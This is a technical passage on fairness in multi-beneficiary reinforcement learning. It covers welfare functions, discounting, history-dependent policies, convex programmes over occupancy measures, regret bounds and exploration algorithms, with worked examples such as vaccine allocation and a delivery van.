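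These differences may come from something other than the criteria, since each agent used a different algorithm, with only three random seeds. The two monthly criteria should nearly agree, because most of the noise averages out over 30 days. Under the published formula, keeping all three workers at 400 scores 0.5 for each, or 1.5 in total. Giving the least skilled worker the worst task every day scores about 1.98, so the rotation was not the best policy for expected welfare either. Sacrificing one worker raises the total because the safety score flattens out at high doses, so more exposure barely lowers the score of someone already far over the limit. None of the concave welfare functions in this report would have this effect if they were applied directly to the doses avoided.

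### Compensation within a life and between lives

Adding up one person's rewards assumes that a later gain can make up for an earlier loss. A welfare function that gives priority to the worse-off does not let one person's gain make up for another's loss in the same way. The usual defence of this difference is the *separateness of persons*. Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* that utilitarianism balances gains and losses across a whole society the way one person balances her own, and so does not take seriously the distinction between persons. Thomas Nagel put the point in terms of compensation. Ida is compensated for a painful treatment if she recovers, but not if she suffers so that Jon can benefit.

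Nagel concluded in his essay "Equality" (1979) that egalitarians should compare people's lives as a whole, not what each person has at a particular time. Maximin of totals fits this view if a run covers a whole life. Most runs are far shorter, and an agent that resets its tallies at the start of each run ignores earlier ones.

Dennis McKerlie challenged the focus on whole lives in "Equality and Time" (1989). He imagined a very unequal society in which the people at the top and the bottom regularly change places. Everyone's life is equally good overall, so someone who compares only whole lives has no objection. Yet at any moment some people live in comfort and others in misery, which many would find objectionable. An alternative is to compare people at each moment, as per-step maximin does. But this gives McKerlie's society the same score as one with a permanent underclass, whose members surely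 have the stronger complaint.

Per-step scoring can also override a person's interests when nobody else is involved. Suppose the agent maximises the sum of the logarithms of each step's rewards, and Ida is the only beneficiary. Rewards of 1 and then 9 score 2.20, while 4 and then 4 score 2.77. The agent would therefore give her a total of 8 instead of 10 to even out her rewards over time, as if Ida today and Ida tomorrow were two people with competing claims. Per-step maximin and the geometric mean avoid this because, for one person, they equal her reward at each step, so their sum is her total reward.

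*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) suggests a middle course of scoring the running totals at several points along the way. It compares two plans for sending 80,000 vaccine doses to countries A and B over four months. The table adds a third plan, in which the countries alternate, and shows doses in thousands.

| Monthly shipments | Lower running total after each month | Average of the four | Final |
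|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to A, A, B, B | 0, 0, 20, 40 | 15 | 40 |
| 20 to A, B, A, B | 0, 20, 20, 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 10 to each country every month | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 25 | 40 |

The three plans are equal when judged by their final totals. Per-step maximin separates only the third plan from the other two, because every shipment in the first two leaves one country with nothing that month. The average of the running scores ranks all three, giving a plan a lower score the longer a country has to wait.

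In Alamdari and colleagues' terminology, *long-term fairness* scores only the final totals, *periodic fairness* scores the running totals at regular intervals, and *anytime fairness* scores them at every step. *Bounded fairness* scores them at checkpoints that depend on events, such as the delivery of each additional million doses. The designer must also decide how to combine the scores, for example by averaging them or by being "Rawlsian with respect to time" and counting only the worst checkpoint. A real example is COVAX, the international programme for distributing COVID-19 vaccines. It aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took past deliveries into account.

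Turning each checkpoint into a single score loses the information about who was behind. Suppose another four months follow the A, A, B, B plan. If B goes first this time, each country has waited once, but if A goes first again, B has waited twice. An anonymous welfare function gives both histories the same score at every checkpoint. To tell them apart, Alamdari and colleagues propose adding up how far each country is above or below the average at every checkpoint. In the first round, A is above the average by 10, 20, 10 and 0, for a total of 40, and B's total is −40. If B goes first in the second round, both totals return to zero, but if A does, they reach 80 and −80. The designer can then penalise the squares of these totals. This treats going first in the second round as compensation for waiting in the first, but that compensation cannot help people in B who died while waiting.

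### What discounting does to people served late

Discounting changes how much each person appears to have received. Suppose γ is 0.9, Ida gets one unit at each of the first ten steps, and Jon gets one at each of the next ten. Each receives 10 units, but Ida's discounted return is 6.51 and Jon's is 2.27.

The effect can be extreme in an endless run. Serving Ida for the first seven steps and Jon forever after gives discounted returns of (5.22, 4.78), while strict alternation gives (5.26, 4.74). Maximin therefore ranks the first plan slightly higher, even though it gives Ida 7 units and Jon 93 over the first hundred steps.

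Whether discounting hurts people who are served late depends on the welfare function. Under a plain sum, a late unit counts for less, so the agent neglects Jon if helping him later means giving up an earlier benefit to Ida. Under maximin, Jon's discounted return is low because his rewards come late, so the agent may give him far more than Ida. A fixed delay doesn't change how Nash welfare ranks policies. If everything Jon gets arrives ten steps later, his return under every policy shrinks by the same factor.

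Discounting is appropriate if early rewards are worth more, as with a vaccine that protects people from the day they receive it, or if the process may stop, since multiplying by 0.9 at each step has the same effect on expected returns as a 10% chance of ending after every step. But engineers often discount for convenience. Siddique and colleagues say that the long-run average per step is often preferable when the interaction goes on for a long time, but that learning is generally easier with discounted rewards. They prove that, under mild conditions, the loss in average welfare from using a discounted objective approaches zero as γ approaches 1. The long-run average has the opposite drawback of ignoring any finite delay, so it treats someone who waits a thousand steps to be served as having lost nothing.

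### Why the best choice depends on the past

Standard planning relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the rest of an optimal policy is optimal from whatever state the agent has reached, however it got there. An algorithm can therefore work backwards from the end and find one best action for each state. The principle fails when the objective is a nonlinear function of total rewards.

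Suppose the agent has one choice left, between giving Ida and Jon (2, 2) and giving them (0, 4). Taken alone, (2, 2) is better under maximin, Nash welfare and Gini welfare with weights 5/9 and 4/9. But if Ida received 4 earlier in the run, the final totals are (6, 2) or (4, 4), and (4, 4) is better under all three functions, so the agent should choose (0, 4). If Jon received the earlier 4 instead, the totals are (2, 6) or (0, 8), and (2, 2) is again the better choice under all three. Under a weighted sum, the earlier 4 would add the same amount to both options and could be ignored. Fan and colleagues give the example of an assistant buying dessert for a household, which has to know who got their favourite last week.

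An agent that ignores the past may also abandon its plan. Siddique and colleagues describe a problem with three states and the same Gini weights, in which the best policy from the first state requires a certain action in the second, but an agent that replans in the second state prefers the other action. Decision theorists call this *dynamic inconsistency*. It also occurs in the dessert-like choice above. Giving Ida 4 and then Jon 4 scores 4 on the Gini function. An agent that replans after the first step and considers only future rewards takes (2, 2) instead, so the run ends at (6, 2), which scores 3.78.

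Policy iteration fails for a related reason. In the two-armed bandit of Cousins and colleagues, where each arm pays either Ida or Jon, it kept switching between the two lopsided policies. If the old policy serves Ida with probability q, making the two values as equal as possible gives a new probability q′, where

q′ − 1/2 = −(γ/(1 − γ)) × (q − 1/2),

cut off at 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, every round multiplies the deviation from an even split by −9. Starting at 0.51, the probability goes to 0.41, then 1, then 0, and alternates between the last two from then on. Each correction is the right size for one step, but the new policy then applies it at every future step as well. Cousins and colleagues note that the swings persist for any γ of at least 1/2 and die out below that. With γ = 1/3, for instance, the probability goes from 1 to 0.25 to 0.625 and settles at 0.5.

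Cousins and colleagues also extend the bandit to show that the best policy depends on where the run began. In one version, Ida gets a head start of α in the first step, and the bandit follows. With γ = 0.9, the bandit's future rewards are worth 9 in total at the start of the run. For α = 1, the two values are equal when

1 + 9q = 9(1 − q),

so the fair stationary policy serves Ida with probability 8/18, or 0.444. If the run starts at the bandit itself, the probability is 0.5, and if Jon has the head start, it is 0.556. The agent faces the same state with the same options in all three cases. In general, Ida's probability is 1/2 − α(1 − γ)/(2γ), and the agent randomises as long as α is below γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 here. (The published condition has γ − 1 in the denominator, evidently a slip, since that would make the bound negative.) If the head start is larger, the agent serves only Jon and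 still cannot make the two values equal.

The policy keeps correcting for the head start after Jon has caught up. He gains on Ida by 0.111 units per step on average, so he catches up after nine steps. After a hundred steps at the bandit, Ida has about 45.4 units and Jon 55.6. Discounting hides this gap because later steps get so little weight when values are computed from the start. If the agent instead treats its current state as a new start at every step, it always uses a probability of 0.5 and never makes up for the head start. Cousins and colleagues conclude that keeping the original start state forever favours one person and resetting it favours the other.

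Using the long-run average avoids this dependence on the start. Siddique and colleagues prove that some optimal policy has the same long-run averages from every starting state if the agent can get from any state to any other, ignoring states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. But any finite head start also disappears from the average, so the agent has no reason to make up for it.

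### Two results that seem to conflict

Siddique and colleagues prove that a stationary policy is enough to maximise the welfare of expected returns, if it may randomise. This does not conflict with the example from Fan and colleagues, where every stationary policy is far from the best, because that example concerns expected welfare.

The proof of the first result uses the occupancy measure x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. Beneficiary i's value is the sum of x(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) over all states and actions, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same value vector. Any policy, even one with memory, has the same occupancy measure as the stationary policy that takes each action in a state with probability equal to that action's share of the state's occupancy. In the bandit, a stationary policy that serves Ida with probability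 0.526 has the same value vector as strict alternation, although its individual runs are quite different.

The example of Fan and colleagues has n people and no discounting. First, a randomly chosen person gets 1 unit. The agent then reaches the same state whoever that was, and gives 1 unit to everyone except one person of its choice. An agent that remembers who got the first unit leaves that person out, so everyone ends with 1 unit and Nash welfare is 1 in every run.

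A stationary policy can't use this information, so whatever its action probabilities, it has a 1/n chance of leaving out the lucky person. If it does, Nash welfare is 1. Otherwise, the lucky person ends with 2 units and someone else with none, so Nash welfare is 0. The expected Nash welfare of any stationary policy is therefore 1/n, which falls towards zero as the number of people grows.

Under the stationary policy that leaves out each person with equal probability, everyone expects 1/n from the first stage and (n − 1)/n from the second. The value vector is therefore (1, 1, …, 1), and the Nash welfare of expected returns is 1. This is the maximum, because every run distributes exactly n units. With ten people, however, the policy's expected Nash welfare is only 0.1, because somebody gets nothing in nine runs out of ten and the welfare of those runs is 0.

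Mertens and colleagues state that, under both criteria, the agent needs to know the reward accrued so far if the welfare function is nonlinear. For the welfare of expected returns, this is true only if the agent is not allowed to randomise and so has to take turns instead.

### Adding the past to the state

The remedy for expected welfare is to make the past part of the state. Alongside the environment's state s, the agent keeps a vector c of accrued rewards, which starts at zero and changes by

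cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + γᵗ rₜ.

The agent then receives a single reward of zero at every step until the run ends, when it receives W(c). The probabilities of what happens next depend only on s, c, the time t and the action, so the enlarged problem is Markov. The best attainable expected welfare U satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation,

U(s, c, t) = maxₐ E( U(s′, c + γᵗ r, t + 1) ),

where s′ is the next state and U equals W(c) at the end. In the example of Fan and colleagues, the last state splits into n versions, one for each lucky person, and each version has its own best action.

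Past and future rewards must be discounted from the same starting step. Fan and colleagues point out that an estimate of future rewards discounted from step t must be multiplied by γᵗ before the agent adds it to the past rewards, c. With γ = 0.9, an agent that skips this multiplication at step 10 gives future rewards almost three times their proper weight.

The drawback of this method is the number of states it needs. In one simulation by Alamdari and colleagues, a shop bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps and serves five customers. The customers' tallies have about 96.6 million possible combinations, and the state must also record who is at the counter. In an endless run, the tallies can grow without limit, so no finite memory can hold them all. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when what the designer tracks for each person takes only finitely many values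 and a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, can work out the current value by reading the history one step at a time.

A smaller memory is sometimes enough. Alamdari and colleagues also tried storing only how far each person is ahead of the worst-off, so that tallies of (100, 102) become (0, 2). This works if the agent maximises maximin or Gini welfare of the final totals without discounting, because adding the same amount to everyone never changes these rankings. Under Nash welfare, which multiplies the totals, it discards information the agent needs. Suppose the agent can add either (1, 1) or (0, 4). Starting from (0, 2), the products are 3 and 0, so (1, 1) is better, but starting from (100, 102), they are 10,403 and 10,600, so (0, 4) is better.

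### What a single reward can express

Some engineers would rather avoid vectors and look for a single reward function that already produces fair behaviour. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a limit on this approach when the reward depends only on the current state and action. They define a task as a ranking of all stationary policies, and keep the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor fixed. If the expected return of some single reward gives the same ranking as a function of the value vector, then so does the expected return of a weighted sum of the beneficiaries' rewards with fixed weights. A single reward can therefore reproduce such a function's ranking only if linear scalarisation can too.

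The two-armed bandit shows why. If a single reward gives x for serving Ida and y for serving Jon, a policy that serves Ida with probability q has value (qx + (1 − q)y)/(1 − γ), which is linear in q. Maximin welfare rises until q is 1/2 and then falls, so no linear function of q can rank the policies the same way. Skalse and Abate show that a single reward can represent maximin only in environments where one beneficiary has the lowest value under every policy, in which case that beneficiary's own reward is enough.

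Skalse and Abate describe their theorem as an analogue of Harsanyi's. Proving it took new work because Harsanyi's premises cover every lottery over outcomes, while policies can produce only some of those lotteries.

Skalse and Abate argue that a reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly as well as put the right one first, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. If it only had to put the right policy first, a single reward could express any deterministic stationary policy, for example by giving a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the action the policy prescribes. Even by that weaker standard, a single reward falls short for fair policies that have to randomise, since it can put the bandit's even split first only in a tie.

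Skalse and Abate explain their result by noting that maximin may require a policy that remembers what each person has received, which maximizing a single reward never requires. This explanation fits expected welfare better than it fits their own definition, which applies maximin to expected returns. Stationary policies, which keep no such memory, are sufficient under that definition. The theorem does not depend on the explanation.

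Skalse and Abate also prove that, for any γ of at least 0.5, no rewriting of a person's reward can turn her return into its logarithm for every sequence of states and actions. Maximising Nash welfare is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms, so such a rewriting would have allowed it to be maximised by adding up the new rewards. A new reward can preserve the return's ranking of sequences only if it multiplies the return by a positive number and adds a constant. Skalse and Abate mention an exception for tree-shaped environments, where each state can be reached by only one path and so reveals the whole history. Adding accrued rewards to the state works for a similar reason, since the state then contains the part of the history that matters.

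The welfare of expected returns can rank a coin toss between two policies above both of them. No single reward can reproduce that ranking, even one that depends on everything that has happened in the run, because the expected reward of the toss is halfway between those of the two policies. An algorithm for this criterion therefore has to work with the value vector itself.

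## Computing a fair policy and the experience it takes

A nonlinear welfare function rules out the ordinary Bellman equation, but not every planning problem becomes hard. Standard optimisation software can find the policy that maximises the welfare of expected returns if the designer knows how the environment works and can list its states in a table. If the agent first has to learn how the environment works, the amount of experience it needs depends partly on how the designer measures welfare.

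### Choosing visits before actions

The method relies on the fact, used in the previous section, that each beneficiary's value Vᵢ is linear in the occupancy measure x(s, a). A table of numbers x(s, a) belongs to some policy exactly when none of them is negative and every state s satisfies a balance condition:

Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′).

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The second sum runs over all s′ and a′. Both sides count visits to s, the left by the action taken there and the right by where the agent came from.

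The planner first finds the best x, then, as before, sets each action's probability in a state to its share of that state's occupancy. In states the agent never visits, the choice of action doesn't matter, and *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) makes all actions equally likely.

The balance conditions are linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope. The values are linear in x, so a concave welfare function of them is also concave in x. Maximising welfare is therefore a convex programme, in which any policy that no small change can improve is optimal overall. Cousins and colleagues show that standard methods come within any chosen error of the best welfare in polynomial time, provided that small changes in the values cannot cause arbitrarily large changes in welfare.

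### Three programmes

For maximin, the planner adds one variable t and solves a linear programme:

maximise t, subject to Vᵢ ≥ t for every beneficiary i and the balance conditions.

Raising t until it meets the lowest value makes it equal to the minimum. For Nash welfare, the planner keeps the balance conditions and maximises

log V₁ + log V₂ + … + log Vₙ.

This objective is not linear, but it is concave. For Gini welfare, Mandal and Gan use the fact that it is the smallest of the weighted sums obtained by permuting the weights:

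maximise t, subject to w_σ(1)V₁ + … + w_σ(n)Vₙ ≥ t for every permutation σ and the balance conditions.

With ten people there are 3,628,800 permutations, but the solver need not write them all out. Given a candidate solution, it can sort the values, put the largest weight on the smallest value and check that one constraint. If the candidate passes, it satisfies all the others too. (Mandal and Gan's appendix sorts the values in the opposite order, which checks the easiest constraint instead of the hardest.)

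A shorter programme uses the running totals introduced earlier. The total held by the k worst-off people is the largest value that

k·tₖ − Σᵢ max(0, tₖ − Vᵢ)

can take as tₖ varies. For values of 1, 9 and 20 and k = 2, setting tₖ to 9 gives 18 − 8 = 10, which is what the poorest two have together. Gini welfare is a weighted sum of these totals with no negative weights, so the planner can maximise everything at once. For ten people this takes about a hundred extra constraints instead of 3.6 million.

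Designers can also add limits on fuel or emissions, and the problem stays convex as long as the limits are convex in x. *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations* (2021) studies such a problem, with a concave objective and convex constraints on long-run averages.

### A van and two districts

Suppose a van starts in the north, where Ida lives, and Jon lives in the south. At each step the van can serve the district it is in, which gives the resident 1 unit, or drive to the other district, which gives nobody anything. Let γ be 0.9. There are four unknowns:

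- a, for serving Ida in the north;
- b, for driving south;
- c, for serving Jon in the south;
- d, for driving back north.

The values are V₁ = a for Ida and V₂ = c for Jon. The balance conditions are

a + b = 1 + 0.9(a + d) in the north,

c + d = 0.9(b + c) in the south.

The first gives b = 1 − 0.1a + 0.9d. Substituting this into the second gives

c = 9 − 0.9a − 1.9d.

Driving back only lowers Jon's value when Ida's is held fixed, so d = 0 in every Pareto-optimal solution. The values of these solutions form the line V₂ = 9 − 0.9V₁, with V₁ between 0 and 10.

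The sum is 9 + 0.1V₁, which is highest when the van never leaves Ida. Maximin requires V₁ = 9 − 0.9V₁, so both values are 9/1.9, or about 4.74. Nash welfare is the product V₁(9 − 0.9V₁), which is highest at V₁ = 5 and V₂ = 4.5.

The Nash policy has a = 5 and d = 0, which gives b = 0.5. The van's total occupancy in the north is 5.5, so it serves Ida there with probability 5/5.5, or 10/11, and drives south with probability 1/11. Once in the south, it stays there.

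| Objective | Chance of staying at each step in the north | Ida's value | Jon's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Nash welfare | 0.909 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Maximin | 0.9 | 4.74 | 4.74 |

Maximizing Gini welfare gives the maximin solution if the worse-off person's weight is above 0.526, and (10, 0) if it is below. The level curves of Gini welfare are made of straight segments, so on a straight frontier the optimum jumps between an endpoint and the point of equality as the weight changes.

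The example also shows why planners should blend occupancy measures and not action probabilities. Always staying gives (10, 0), and leaving at once gives (0, 9). Averaging their occupancy measures gives the Nash solution (5, 4.5). If their action probabilities are averaged instead, the van leaves the north with probability 1/2 at every step, which gives about (0.91, 8.18). *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that the problem is not convex in a policy's parameters, although it is convex in the occupancy measure when the environment is small and known.

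When fixed weights make the Nash solution optimal, other policies tie with it, just as (10, 0) and (0, 10) tied with the even split between them earlier. Here the appropriate weights are 1/5 for Ida and 1/4.5 for Jon, and they give every policy that never drives back a score of exactly 2, including the one that never serves Jon. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) proves that for some concave objectives, no fixed reward function has the same set of optimal occupancy measures.

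### Learning by optimism

Mandal and Gan study an agent that knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. It acts for T episodes, each lasting H steps, without discounting, in an environment with S states and A actions. Every reward lies between 0 and 1. The agent's *regret* is the welfare of the best policy minus that of the policy it used, summed over all episodes. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per episode approaches zero.

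Their algorithm repeats four steps.

1. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and where each attempt led.
2. It considers every transition model that fits these counts. After N attempts at an action, a model's probabilities may differ from the observed frequencies by a total of at most √(4S log(SAt/δ)/N), where t is the number of the episode and δ sets the risk of excluding the true model.
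3. From all these models and all policies, it picks the pair with the highest welfare.
4. It follows that policy for one episode and updates the counts.

The third step is called optimistic planning. If the true model is among the candidates, the welfare the agent predicts is at least as high as the best it could achieve. Its regret in an episode therefore cannot exceed the gap between the welfare it predicted for its policy and the welfare that policy achieves. A large gap means the policy goes through parts of the environment that the agent knows poorly, so following it collects the missing data. Quadrupling the number of attempts halves the margin in step 2.

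Step 3 involves infinitely many models, but Mandal and Gan make it computable by treating the choice of a model as part of each action. The planner then picks both what to do and the most favourable plausible result. This gives a programme with infinitely many variables but few constraints, so they solve its dual, which has few variables but infinitely many constraints. The computing time is polynomial for maximin and Nash welfare. For Gini welfare it grows as n^O(n), because their programme has a constraint for every permutation. The shorter Gini programme above would probably avoid this growth.

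Their regret bounds, without constants and logarithmic factors, are as follows.

| Welfare function | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Nash welfare, as a product | n Hⁿ⁺¹ S √(AT) | n (H/2)ⁿ √(SAT) |
| Maximin | H² S √(AT) | √(HSAT) |
| Gini | H² S √(AT) | √(HSAT) |

(The proofs give each state a separate copy for every step and then write S for the larger number. In terms of the original states, the upper bounds may therefore be higher by a factor of H, but this affects all three alike.)

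### How much of the exponential is a matter of units

Mandal and Gan's upper bound for Nash welfare grows exponentially with the number of people, n, because they measure Nash welfare as a product of n values. Each value can be as large as H, so the product can reach Hⁿ, while maximin and Gini welfare never exceed H. Dividing each upper bound by the largest possible welfare gives n H S √(AT) for Nash welfare and H S √(AT) for the other two, which differ only by a factor of n.

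The exponential factor comes from multiplying the n people's values. Each value is at most H, so an error in one person's value changes the product by at most Hⁿ⁻¹ times that error. Each person's errors add up to about H² S √(AT) during learning, so the total error in the product across all n people is at most about n Hⁿ⁺¹ S √(AT).

The lower bound has the same origin. In the environment Mandal and Gan use to prove it, the agent has to find the one action that is slightly more likely than the rest to lead to a good state, which gives everybody a reward of 1 per step. Because all n people receive identical rewards, the product, the minimum and the Gini score rank all policies the same way. Suppose there are five people, and the best policy gives each of them 6 while the agent's policy gives each of them 5. The regret is 1 under maximin and 7,776 − 3,125 = 4,651 under the product.

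Dividing by Hⁿ makes the lower bound for Nash welfare look somewhat smaller than it should, because the best policy in that environment achieves only about (H/2)ⁿ. Dividing by the best policy's value instead gives a lower bound of order n √(SAT). The factor n remains because a 1% loss for each of n people lowers a product by about n%, but lowers the geometric mean by only 1%.

Zhang, Vuong and Luo (2024), in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, study the geometric mean in bandits with n people, K actions and rewards between 0 and 1. Earlier work had found regret of order √T over T rounds for the product. For the geometric mean, they give an algorithm with regret of order K^(2/n) T^((n−1)/n), up to logarithmic factors, and prove that no algorithm can improve the dependence on T. This is still √T with two people, but T^(3/4) with four. With four people, cutting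 the average regret per round to a tenth therefore takes about 10,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times under a √T bound.

The reason is that the geometric mean, unlike the product, is sensitive to errors near zero. If three people have a value of 1 and a fourth has 0.0001, mistaking the fourth value for zero changes the geometric mean by 0.1 but the product by only 0.0001. To deal with this, Zhang and colleagues use confidence margins that are narrower for actions with low observed rewards. Their proof treats two cases separately. If anyone's value is very small, welfare is low anyway, which limits the effect of an error. If everyone's value is above a threshold, the slope of the geometric mean is limited.

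So the factor Hⁿ mostly reflects the choice of units, while the slow rate in T reflects a real difficulty that arises when people have almost nothing. A bandit is a reinforcement-learning problem with one state and one step, so an algorithm for the general problem with unknown rewards cannot guarantee a faster rate in T. But this is a worst-case bound, and learning may be faster if every reasonable policy leaves everyone well above zero.

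Zhang and colleagues also consider rewards that can change arbitrarily from round to round. If the agent sees only the rewards of the action it took, no algorithm can make the average regret vanish, whether welfare is the product or the geometric mean. If it also sees what the other actions would have paid, regret of order √T is possible again. (The similarly named "Nash regret" in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) is a different quantity, which takes the geometric mean over rounds and not over the people whom each action affects.)

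The definition of regret matters for maximin too. Suppose a fair policy would give Ida and Jon 5 each per episode, and an agent instead gives 10 to Ida in odd episodes and 10 to Jon in even ones. The minimum is 0 in every episode, so regret grows by 5 each time, but after a hundred episodes both have received 500, the same as under the fair policy. For cases where people care about their totals over all episodes, Mandal and Gan define a weaker regret that takes the minimum after adding up the episodes. Their bound for it is H S √(AT), lower by a factor of H. Their algorithm uses two learners. One maximises a weighted sum of rewards, and the other keeps changing the weights to make that sum as low as possible, which shifts weight to whoever has fallen behind.

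### Judging policies instead of actions

A common guarantee in single-reward learning limits the number of mistakes, meaning actions whose expected return is more than a small amount below the best. Cousins and colleagues argue that this guarantee doesn't work for welfare. In the two-armed bandit, the fair stationary policy serves Ida half the time and a lopsided one serves her every time, so one can't tell from a single action whether the agent is behaving fairly. The best policy also depends on the starting state, so even the action probabilities can't be judged without knowing that state.

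They therefore require the agent to state its whole policy. At every step, the agent does one of two things:

- It takes an exploration action, and observes the rewards and the next state.
- It announces an exploitation policy, and observes no rewards.

In the KWIK-AF model of Cousins and colleagues, an adversary supplies the welfare function at each step and also picks the next state after the agent announces a policy. The agent succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it takes only a limited number of exploration actions over its endless lifetime and every policy it announces achieves welfare within ε of the best possible from the current state. "AF" stands for "adversarial fair", and "KWIK" for "knows what it knows", an older framework in which a learner must either answer correctly or admit that it does not know.

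The adversary represents whatever is outside the agent's control. Society may change its view of fairness, or an operator may run the policy for one step, for a whole episode or from a new starting state each time. A learner that succeeds against an adversary succeeds in all these settings. But the guarantee is about how well each policy would do if the agent followed it from the current state onward. If the operator asks for a new policy at every step, each one can be nearly optimal even though the agent never makes up for a head start. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that how people use the policies matters as much for fairness as the policies themselves.

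### How E4 explores

Their algorithm, Equitable Explicit Explore Exploit (E4), adapts the E3 algorithm that Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002. E4 sorts the states into three groups.

- A state is *unknown* until the agent has tried every action there often enough. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least.
- A known state is *outer-known* if the agent has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown state from it within a fixed number of steps. From there, the agent follows the policy most likely to reach one.
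- All other known states are *inner-known*. There, the agent computes the policy with the highest welfare in its estimated model and announces it.

In an inner-known state, the agent is very unlikely to reach an unknown state before discounting makes further rewards negligible, so the values in its model are close to the true ones. From an outer-known state, every attempt to reach an unknown state has at least a minimum chance of success, and each visit adds data, so exploration must end.

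The number of exploration actions is at most of order

|S|² |A| L³ log(|S||A|n/δ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. L is λR/(ε(1 − γ)) multiplied by a logarithmic factor, and R is the largest reward. The constant λ measures how sensitive welfare is to errors. Cousins and colleagues require the *Lipschitz condition* that if no person's value changes by more than some amount, welfare changes by at most λ times that amount.

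For maximin and Gini welfare, λ is 1. The bound then grows only logarithmically with the number of people, so a thousand beneficiaries need little more exploration than ten. Power means with p below 0 also satisfy the condition, but λ can depend on the number of people, n. For the harmonic mean, λ equals n, because when everyone else has a value of 1, raising one person's value from zero to a tiny amount v raises welfare by about nv. Since the bound contains λ³, a thousand beneficiaries could then need far more exploration than ten.

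As noted earlier, the condition fails for 0 ≤ p < 1, so E4 has no guarantee for Nash welfare (p = 0). Zhang and colleagues do have a bound for learning Nash welfare in bandits, but their rate is slow for the same reason that the condition fails. Adding a constant c to each value before maximising the sum of the logarithms would restore the condition, with λ = n/c, but the ranking would again depend on units.

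Even where the guarantee holds, it requires too much exploration to be practical for a delivery company. For the van with two states and two actions, if the designer wants maximin welfare to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the published formula gives a planning horizon of 61 steps and about 12 billion attempts at each action in each state. The result does show that the exploration needed grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Cousins and colleagues say that a more careful analysis could lower the number of attempts, for instance when each action can lead to only a few states.

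Cousins and colleagues also warn that exploration may harm some groups more than others. E4 limits how many exploration actions the agent takes, but not how the harm from them is distributed among groups. Regret does count the welfare lost during learning. An alternative is to start from an existing policy and accept only changes that don't make performance worse, but Cousins and colleagues object that this treats the status quo, including any injustice in it, as the standard.

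### Why separate explorers miss compromises

Combining data from a standard learning algorithm that explores for Ida and another that explores for Jon might seem to save effort, but it can leave too little data on the fair choice. Cousins and colleagues show this using their bandit with a third arm, which pays both people 2/3 and is the best choice under maximin. Ida's algorithm soon finds that this arm pays her less than her favourite, which pays 1, and mostly stops trying it. Jon's algorithm does the same.

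If the rewards are noisy, the two algorithms also collect too little data. Ida's algorithm only has to distinguish a mean reward of 2/3 from 1 to learn that the third arm is worse than her favourite. The agent has to distinguish 2/3 from 1/2 to learn that the third arm beats an even mixture of the other two. That gap is half as large, and the number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the agent needs about four times as many trials.

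In a larger environment, the compromise may be in a place that neither algorithm would visit, such as a depot halfway between two districts. E4 avoids this problem by exploring every state it can reach with reasonable probability, whatever the rewards. Optimistic planning also avoids it, because it uses welfare to direct exploration and keeps trying the third arm as long as some plausible model gives that arm the highest welfare.

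### Beyond small tables

All these methods store separate numbers for every state and action, which becomes impractical in large environments. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) treats environments whose transition probabilities depend on a limited number of known features. Its algorithm repeatedly estimates the current policy's occupancy measure, uses the slope of the objective as a temporary reward, and improves the policy with an added bonus for uncertain actions. For the version that reuses old data, the number of runs needed grows as 1/ε², but the guarantee also includes an error that depends on the class of policies.

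This does not directly improve the results for fair learning. Lin and colleagues assume that the objective is a sum of separate functions for each step, and that its slope for one state and action depends only on how often the agent visits that pair, or at most on a limited number of pairs. Nash welfare of total rewards generally violates both assumptions. The slope of its logarithm for a state and action is

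r₁(s, a)/V₁ + … + rₙ(s, a)/Vₙ,

and each Vᵢ depends on everything the policy does. When the van serves Jon more often in the south, his value rises and every other reward he could receive counts for less.

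## Training neural-network policies on a welfare function

A traffic controller that observes the queue and waiting time in every lane rarely observes the same state twice, so it cannot use a table with an entry for each state. Its policy is instead a neural network, a function with thousands or more adjustable parameters θ that takes in the state and gives a probability for each action. Training changes the parameters in small steps, each of which should raise the objective, which in this section is still the welfare of expected returns.

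### Weights that follow the values

Welfare depends on the values, and the values depend on θ, so the chain rule gives

∇W = (∂W/∂V₁) ∇V₁ + … + (∂W/∂Vₙ) ∇Vₙ.

Here ∇Vᵢ is the gradient of beneficiary i's value, the list of rates at which that value changes with each parameter. Standard policy-gradient algorithms estimate it from sample runs, as they would if i's reward were the only one. The only new part is the weight in front, the rate at which welfare rises with i's value. The weights for values of 2 and 8 compare as follows.

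| Welfare function | Weight on the worse-off : weight on the better-off |
|---|---|
| Sum | 1 : 1 |
| Gini (2/3, 1/3) | 2 : 1 |
| Nash | 4 : 1 |
| Power mean, p = −1 | 16 : 1 |
| Maximin | all on the worse-off |

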